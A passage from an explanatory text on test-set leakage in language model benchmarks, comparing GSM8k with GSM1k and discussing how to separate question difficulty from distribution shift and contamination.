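| Models that may have trained on the old test | Drop, larger for those that memorised more | Drop | Drop |

Zhang and colleagues made all three comparisons. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder for them. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because such early models could solve few problems of either kind. When asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, people succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the new problems were not noticeably different. These results and the uneven drop make leakage the best explanation.

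Human results are an imperfect measure of how hard a test is for models. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question people found hardest were often the ones models did best on, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People made many mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and few on counting objects, where models did badly. A new test could therefore be harder for every model without being harder for people. Older models are a better control, provided they do well enough on the task for a drop to show.

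It is easier to separate difficulty from distribution shift if the test stays the same and the training data change, because the difficulty of the questions then can't explain any difference between the models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimate that with unlimited parameters and data, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu would reach a loss of 2.12 on HellaSwag, while one trained only on StarCoder, the collection of computer code, would reach 2.48. If neither collection contains the test questions, the difference of 0.36 is an effect of distribution shift. Researchers could measure leakage in the same way by training two copies of a model and adding the test questions to the data of only one.

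These experiments require training models from scratch on known data, which is affordable only for fairly small models. For a large commercial model with secret training data, testing on new private questions can show that an old score was too high, as GSM1k did, but not that the model would do well on an unfamiliar kind of question, because nobody outside the company knows which kinds are unfamiliar to it.
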